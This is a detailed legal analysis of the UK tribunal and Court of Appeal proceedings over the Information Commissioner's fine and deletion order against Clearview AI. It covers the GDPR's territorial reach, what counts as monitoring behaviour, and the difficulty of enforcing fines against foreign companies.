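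The Upper Tribunal was not satisfied that the private contractors among Clearview's clients had immunity either. The First-tier Tribunal's finding about their "functions" was too vague to show that they exercised sovereign authority, which would depend on their specific tasks and their arrangements with the state. Clearview had the burden of proof under the Court of Appeal's 2024 ruling on penalties in *Doorstep Dispensaree v Information Commissioner*, and the Upper Tribunal judges knew of no evidence that would have shown the contractors exercised such authority.

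The Commissioner also warned that Clearview's approach could leave its processing unregulated. If Clearview served a UK police force, the separate data protection rules for law enforcement would cover the force but not Clearview. If the force's status also took Clearview outside the GDPRs, no data protection law would apply to the company. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* suggests that the tribunal left this concern aside because Clearview's connection to its state clients was too weak. The judges said they did not need the argument because they had already settled what the exclusion meant.

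### How broadly to read a law that applies abroad

Clearview argued that Article 3(2)(b) should be read narrowly because it applies to companies in other countries. UK courts presume that legislation does not apply abroad unless it indicates otherwise. In *KBR v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), for example, the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use a domestic statute to demand documents held overseas by an American company with no presence in the UK. Proops argued that courts should be similarly cautious about how far a law extends when it does apply abroad, and that the tribunal should choose the narrowest reading the words allowed. She added that this was more important because the GDPR imposes heavy obligations and penalties.

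The Upper Tribunal replied that *KBR* concerned a statute that did not expressly apply to foreign companies, whereas legislators had written Article 3(2) to cover them. The judges would take comity into account but otherwise interpret the rule by its words and purpose. This decided much of the argument about "related to", because Proops had conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary linguistic reading.

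### Monitoring without anyone watching

The Upper Tribunal rejected the First-tier Tribunal's finding that Clearview did not itself monitor behaviour. It considered the focus on facial vectors too narrow, because Clearview also collected and stored the photographs and the text around them.

Clearview argued that monitoring requires someone to watch or analyse behaviour. It said that nobody at the company could see the data and that the software arranged them by face rather than by behaviour. The company relied on *Soriano*, in which Lord Justice Warby said that merely collecting information about a person's behaviour might not be enough to count as monitoring.

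The Commissioner's counsel gave the example of a hotel that leaves a CCTV camera running in its lobby. The judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring people even if nobody ever watches the recording, because it records them so that someone can check the footage if needed. Recital 24 supports this approach because its test for monitoring includes the "potential subsequent use" of profiling techniques. As for the arrangement by face, the tribunal pointed out that anyone who wants to monitor people would file the information by person.

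The tribunal also drew on guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. The guidelines do not bind UK courts, but the Court of Appeal had treated them as relevant in *Soriano*. The Board counts CCTV and tracking by cookies as monitoring, but not all online collection or analysis of personal data. In its view, monitoring implies that the controller has a specific purpose for collecting and reusing information about behaviour, and any later profiling is important in deciding whether the activity counts as monitoring.

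The Upper Tribunal accepted that gathering information alone was unlikely to count as monitoring behaviour. But Clearview also analysed the material, sorted it by person and stored it for clients to search. Its "Lunch and Learn" marketing materials presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as to identify them. The judges concluded that, on the facts already found in 2023, the First-tier Tribunal would have had to find that Clearview was monitoring behaviour if it had applied the right test.

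The comparison with CCTV is convincing about automation but less so about purpose. A hotel installs a camera to record what people do, whereas Clearview's scrapers search for faces and capture conduct because it happens to be in the same pictures. The marketing materials are therefore important evidence, because they show that Clearview knew the conduct was valuable to its clients and sold the service partly on that basis.

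### Processing related to a client's monitoring

The finding that Clearview itself monitored behaviour was enough to bring it within Article 3(2)(b). The judges also upheld the First-tier Tribunal's conclusion that Clearview's processing was "related to" its clients' monitoring, which gives the Commissioner a second basis for jurisdiction if the first fails. They did not adopt all of the First-tier Tribunal's reasoning, finding that it had misread the facts of *Soriano* and that its worry about companies outsourcing their monitoring was unnecessary, because outsourcing would create an agency relationship.

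The Upper Tribunal started from the ordinary meaning of "related to", which is that two things have some connection. Proops pointed out that the same words introduce Article 3(2)(a), on offering goods and services. She argued that this rule covers only the company making the offer, so the rule on monitoring should cover only the company that monitors. The judges answered that the words can indicate a connection in both rules without requiring the same kind. Clearview also cited European Commission documents from 2012 and 2016 that described the law as applying to foreign companies that monitor people. The judges gave the documents little weight because they were brief, general summaries.

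The European Data Protection Board's guidelines include an example that supports the Commissioner. An American company runs a health app that monitors users in the EU, and another American company stores the app's data. The Board considers the storage company's processing to be covered by the GDPR because it is connected to the app company's monitoring. Clearview objected that the storage company follows the app company's instructions, whereas Clearview was independent of its clients. The tribunal accepted that the situations differed, but the example still shows that one company's monitoring can bring another's processing within Article 3(2)(b). The example is weaker support for applying the rule to two independent controllers, and the tribunal had to rely mainly on the Article's broad wording for that.

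Clearview then argued that monitoring by foreign states could not count because the GDPRs do not govern it. Proops called the opposite view a "jurisdictional hokey-cokey", in which Article 2 excludes the monitoring and Article 3 brings it back in. The tribunal replied that the monitoring remained excluded. The notices concerned Clearview's processing, and the police force's monitoring was relevant only because that processing was connected to it, so the force itself acquired no duties.

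Clearview also objected on grounds of legal certainty, arguing that a foreign company cannot know what its clients do with search results and so cannot know whether the GDPRs apply to it. The judges were not persuaded, because Clearview had sold the service as a tool for investigations. It might not know what happened after a particular search, but it knew in general how clients used the results.

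Clearview also argued that there was too little evidence that its clients had monitored people in the UK. The First-tier Tribunal had called it "less likely" that a search would return a UK resident, which Clearview took to mean improbable. The Upper Tribunal read the phrase to mean less likely than the presence of UK faces in the database, which was inevitable. It upheld the inference that clients had probably monitored some people in the UK, given the size of the database and the international nature of crime.

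Proops argued that, even so, it would be disproportionate to impose the whole GDPR on a company because of a trivial amount of UK monitoring. The judges found no minimum amount in Article 3(2)(b). They treated jurisdiction as a yes-or-no question and left proportionality for the later hearing on whether to penalise Clearview and by how much. That hearing can address whether a fine is disproportionate, but a foreign company with very little UK data may still have to comply with the GDPR's other duties.

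### The same photograph under both rulings

Suppose the football match in the earlier example was in Leeds, the friend lives in the UK, and the detective works for a foreign police force and wants to know what the friend has been doing. The two tribunals would analyse the photograph as follows.

| Event | 2023 ruling | 2025 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview copies the photograph and stores it with a facial vector | Clearview is not monitoring the friend, but its processing is related to its clients' monitoring | Clearview is monitoring the friend, even if no client ever searches for them |
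| The detective uploads a probe image and studies the results | The detective is monitoring the friend, and Clearview's search is related to that | The same |
| Clearview points out that the detective works for a foreign state | The GDPRs cover neither the detective's processing nor Clearview's | The GDPRs do not cover the detective's processing, but they do cover Clearview's |

The tribunals therefore agree that Clearview is within the GDPRs' territorial scope, but they disagree about when the monitoring begins. The case was decided on a separate disagreement about whether the detective's status also protects Clearview. The 2025 ruling leaves some doubt about whether Clearview monitors a friend who appears in only one picture, because the tribunal did not decide how little Clearview could hold about someone and still be monitoring them. Its main illustration was a man whose material filled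 more than 90 pages of the evidence.

### The order

The Upper Tribunal set aside the 2023 decision and sent the case back to a new panel of the First-tier Tribunal for an oral hearing. The panel must accept that the Commissioner had jurisdiction to issue both notices. It must also keep the earlier findings of fact, subject to the Upper Tribunal's criticism of the finding about private contractors.

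The ruling removed the decision that had defeated the notices, but Clearview's original appeal against them is still open, and the new panel could find that the company broke no law or that the fine was too high. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* reported that the ruling had "restored" the fine, which is right only in the sense that the earlier decision no longer stands. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal* explains more precisely that the First-tier Tribunal must now consider Clearview's substantive appeal.

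In the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Edwards welcomed the ruling as protecting people from having their images "unlawfully scraped". But the new panel still has to decide, among other questions, whether the scraping was unlawful. The ICO noted on 19 December 2025 that the Upper Tribunal had since given Clearview permission to challenge the jurisdiction ruling in the Court of Appeal.

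## The Court of Appeal case and what it means for AI companies abroad

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026, as case CA-2026-000226, and had not ruled by 6 December. Clearview wants the court to overturn the Upper Tribunal's decision in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), which held that the Commissioner had the power to issue the notices. The Upper Tribunal itself gave permission for the appeal on 19 December 2025, according to *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ashfords. A second appeal like this one must raise an important point of principle or practice, or there must be some other compelling reason to hear it, so the permission is better evidence that the questions are important than that Clearview is likely to win.

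Timothy Pitt-Payne KC again led for the Commissioner's side, which now appeared as the Information Commission. Anya Proops KC again led for Clearview, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026). Privacy International intervened again, and its 18-page written argument is the main public source on what the parties disputed. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes that document and warns that it gives an advocate's version of Clearview's case. Neither Clearview's written argument nor the Commission's was published with it.

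### How the three grounds fit together

According to Privacy International, Clearview makes three arguments. It denies that it monitors the behaviour of people in the UK and that its processing is "related to" monitoring by its clients. It also argues that, even if its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, the processing is exempt because it forms part of a service to foreign states.

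Clearview can win without succeeding on all three, but it has to succeed on the first. The Upper Tribunal gave two separate reasons why Article 3(2)(b) covers the company, its own monitoring and its clients' monitoring, and Clearview must defeat both. It could defeat the second by persuading the court either that a client's monitoring does not bring the supplier within the law or that the supplier is exempt when the client is a foreign state.

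The exemption does not help Clearview if Clearview itself monitors people. Privacy International argues that in that case the appeal "must be dismissed", because Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities. Privacy International opposes Clearview, but its description fits Proops's concession in the Upper Tribunal that the scraping and arranging of photographs did not merge with any client's work. She argued that the scraping and arranging fell outside the GDPRs only because it was not monitoring. If the Court of Appeal decides that it was, Clearview has no other argument that the law does not apply to it.

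Clearview's work for private contractors could also limit the exemption's effect. The Upper Tribunal doubted that these contractors have immunity. Unless Clearview overcomes those doubts, its searches for them could still be related to monitoring by clients without immunity, even if its searches for police forces are exempt.

### Clearview's case and the replies

Clearview told the court that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that the deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Clearview's fuller arguments are on record only from the Upper Tribunal, and they may have changed since.

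Clearview argued that nobody watches the data. The Commissioner's counsel replied that Clearview's scrapers visit websites almost constantly and "see" far more than a person could. The judges added that Clearview may already hold material showing someone's job, relationships and arrests, filed under that person's face, before any client uploads a probe image.

On the monitoring done by its clients, Clearview relied on a Supreme Court case about smoking. The court had held that the ban on smoking in public places did not bind the Crown and so did not protect people in prisons, although protecting health was plainly a good purpose. Proops argued from this that a good purpose does not justify stretching a law, and that Article 3(2)(b) should cover only the company doing the monitoring. The comparison is not close, because the smoking case depended on a presumption that legislation does not bind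 the Crown unless it says so, whereas Article 3(2) expressly covers foreign companies.

Clearview's stronger argument is probably that it does not itself monitor people. The First-tier Tribunal agreed, *Soriano* left the point open, and under the European guidelines some online collection of personal data is not monitoring. The argument about its clients looks harder to win, since Proops conceded that the Commissioner's reading of "related to" was "tenable". In reply to Clearview's argument on the exemption, Privacy International says that only governments can claim the protection governments have.

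The warning about the business failing probably reflects Clearview's inability to tell which faces belong to UK residents. If it were ordered to delete all UK residents' faces, it might have to either disobey or delete far more than the order covers, unless filters like those it adopted for Illinois are enough. If the Upper Tribunal was right to leave proportionality for the later hearing, it is up to the First-tier Tribunal to consider the effect on Clearview's business.

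### Whether the fine and the order apply now

Clearview does not have to pay the fine or delete any data while its appeal is undecided. Under Schedule 16 to the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner cannot take action to recover a penalty until any appeals against it have ended. Under section 150, a company that appeals against an enforcement notice does not have to comply with it until the appeal is decided or withdrawn. The Commissioner can override this in urgent cases, but evidently did not treat this case as urgent, since the notice reportedly gave Clearview six months to comply.

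The Upper Tribunal set aside the 2023 ruling, which left Clearview's original appeal undecided again. The notices therefore still exist but have no force for now. If Clearview wins in the Court of Appeal, the notices will probably be cancelled permanently. If it loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal. The Supreme Court could reverse either result if it takes the case.

### What the First-tier Tribunal would have to decide

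The new panel would have to decide whether Clearview committed the breaches described in the notices, whether a fine was justified and how large it should be, and whether the order to stop and delete should stand. It can review the Commissioner's findings of fact and replace a notice with a different one, so it is not limited to upholding or cancelling each notice.

Clearview would bear the burden of proof in its appeal under the Court of Appeal's 2024 decision in *Doorstep Dispensaree*, which concerned a pharmacy that had received the first fine under the GDPR. The pharmacy argued that a regulator should have to justify any penalty it imposes. Lord Justice Newey disagreed, relying on a general principle that whoever appeals against a public authority's enforcement action has to prove their case. He also noted that the pharmacy, unlike the Commissioner, was in a position to know the true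 facts. The tribunal still considers the matter afresh, but it does not have to start from a "blank sheet of paper" (ICO, *Court of Appeal rejects appeal against UK Information Commissioner’s monetary penalty notice*, 2024).

The rule matters only when the evidence leaves a question open, and Newey expected that to be uncommon. It could matter more in Clearview's case than in most, because Clearview holds much of the relevant information, such as its turnover. If Clearview argues that the fine is too high or that deletion would ruin it, the panel can expect it to provide accounts and technical evidence. For several of the alleged breaches, the GDPRs also require a controller to show that it complied, so Clearview would have to show a legal ground for the scraping as well as criticise the Commissioner's reasoning.

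*Doorstep Dispensaree* was about a fine, but the same burden very likely applies to the deletion order, because the principle Newey relied on had already covered enforcement notices in planning law.

An appellant with the burden of proof can still get a fine reduced. According to Lockley (2024), the First-tier Tribunal reduced the pharmacy's fine because the Commissioner had made a mistake of fact. Clearview would also keep some helpful findings from 2023, such as the finding that its technology cannot determine where a person lives. However, the finding that it did not even filter out photographs tagged with a UK location would count against it.

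### Three companies with no UK customers

The ICO expects the 2025 ruling to "guide future cases" on jurisdiction. A commercial purpose is not enough to bring an overseas company under the law without some connection to the monitoring of what people do in the UK. Legal IT Insider's *Clearview AI’s UK ruling* goes further than the judges did, suggesting that the law can apply to an overseas company that processes UK residents' data "for its own commercial purposes", even if it does not monitor UK customers.

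Automatically collecting and sorting data can count as monitoring if the purpose is to allow profiling later, so whether UK data protection law applies to a foreign company depends on what it collects and why.

Suppose a company in Singapore scrapes photographs, groups them by face and sells searches to private investigators in Asia. Under the judgment, which addresses this case almost directly, UK data protection law covers the company if its database shows what people in the UK have been doing. This applies even if nobody in the UK can buy a search and few of the faces are British, since the judges found no minimum amount. The company could not use Clearview's exemption argument, because its clients are not states.

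It is less certain whether the law covers a service that holds one passport-style photograph of each person and only confirms whether two faces match. The First-tier Tribunal thought that identifying someone was not in itself monitoring, and the Upper Tribunal relied on the large amount of information about behaviour in Clearview's files. Such a service is therefore probably not covered, though this is an inference from the tribunals' reasoning.

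Suppose an American data broker buys records of people's purchases, movements and browsing, combines them into a profile of each person, and sells the profiles to advertisers outside the UK. No tribunal has ruled on a business like this in the Clearview case, but it would probably count as monitoring, because the broker sorts its data by person, as Clearview does, and its product is built on profiling. The European guidelines list behavioural advertising, location tracking for marketing and surveys based on individual profiles as possible examples of monitoring.

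The broker might fall outside the law if it held only fixed details such as names and dates of birth, which the First-tier Tribunal did not regard as behaviour. It could not claim ignorance of what its customers do with the profiles if its own sales material describes those uses. When Clearview tried that argument, the judges pointed to how it had marketed its service.

The hardest case is a foreign developer that trains a language model on text copied from much of the public web, including posts by and about people in the UK. Neither tribunal decided anything about training a general model, but the Clearview litigation may still prove important for how AI companies can use personal data to train models, as Ashfords says.

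The developer is arguably covered. It collects personal data automatically and on a huge scale, and the Upper Tribunal thought the law should be read as a response to "Big Data". No human has to look at the data for the law to apply. Some customers may use the finished model to find out about particular people, and the judges were willing to consider later use by others. They also rejected Clearview's claim that "related to" requires the strongest possible connection, but didn't decide how weak a connection would be enough.

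The arguments against are stronger, at least for training on its own. The Upper Tribunal accepted that gathering information about behaviour was unlikely to be enough. Clearview also filed its material by person so that clients could look people up, and the First-tier Tribunal found that it had no other purpose. A developer usually wants text to teach a model about language and the world, and has no reason to keep a file on each person mentioned. A customer might later ask about one of those people, but that connection is much looser than the one between Clearview and the police forces that paid it for face searches.

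Whether the law applies could depend on the product. The European guidelines apply the test to each processing activity separately, so the same developer might be outside the law when it trains a model but within it when it sells a tool that compiles reports on named individuals. If it offered a chatbot to people in the UK, the separate rule on goods and services could cover that processing whether or not the developer was monitoring them.

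These answers apply only while the 2025 ruling stands. If the Court of Appeal decides that monitoring requires active analysis, the broker would probably still be covered because it builds the profiles itself, but whether the face-search company is covered would depend on its customers. If the court also decides that a customer's monitoring does not bring its supplier under the law, the face-search company could escape coverage entirely, and the argument for covering the model developer would be very weak.

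### Collecting fines and enforcing orders abroad

Legal power over a company is of little use if the company has no assets in the country to seize. In the Upper Tribunal, Proops cited the futility of legislating for foreigners abroad as a reason to read the GDPRs narrowly. The judges answered that the GDPRs expressly apply abroad, but that does not solve the practical problem of enforcement.

EU regulators have already had difficulty enforcing their decisions against Clearview. Italy fined the company €20 million in early 2022, rejecting its argument that it was outside the GDPR, and Greece and France imposed fines of the same size later that year. The French regulator also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France and to delete what it had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In 2023 it demanded a further €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof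 that it had complied. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

Privacy International, an opponent in the case, writes that Clearview has "rejected, ignored or evaded the fines issued". The charity's list of countries includes Australia, where the regulator ordered deletion but did not impose a fine. However, the French follow-up penalty and Clearview's own statements also suggest that the company has paid none of the European fines. The Australian deletion order still stands, but the regulator decided in 2024 not to pursue the company further for the time being.

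The UK regulator would have similar trouble. Once the appeals are over, it can ask an English court to make the fine recoverable like a court judgment, which works against a company with assets in England. Clearview has its main place of business in New York, and New York's statute on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. The deletion order would be no easier to enforce there because it is not a money judgment. The ICO told The Verge in 2022 that it could fine Clearview again if the company ignored the order, but TechSpot pointed out that the regulator had no other way to make it comply.

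The monitoring rule in Article 3(2)(b) matters most for companies that have neither an office nor customers in the UK, but a UK regulator is least able to collect fines from those companies. A large AI developer with a London office has much more to lose from a fine, but the regulator will often have a simpler basis for jurisdiction over it than monitoring.

A fine that a regulator cannot collect may still lose a company business. Silicon UK's *Clearview AI Fined £7.5m Over Facial Recognition Data* observed in 2022 that such penalties restrict Clearview's ability to sell outside the United States. A UK police force that wanted to use the service would answer to the same regulator, which can easily take enforcement action against the force. The effect elsewhere is limited, and Privacy International reports that Clearview has been expanding into countries such as Argentina.

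Compensation from private claims might be enforceable in New York where a fine is not, because the state's exclusion of penalties does not cover ordinary compensation. Proops warned the Upper Tribunal that companies within the GDPRs face mass claims in the civil courts. Claimants would still have to persuade an American court that the English court had proper authority over Clearview, which would be difficult because the company does no business in England.

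The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025, hoping to make the managers personally liable, particularly if they travel to Europe. The UK regulator has less scope to pursue criminal charges, because ignoring an enforcement notice under the 2018 Act can lead to a further fine but is not a crime.
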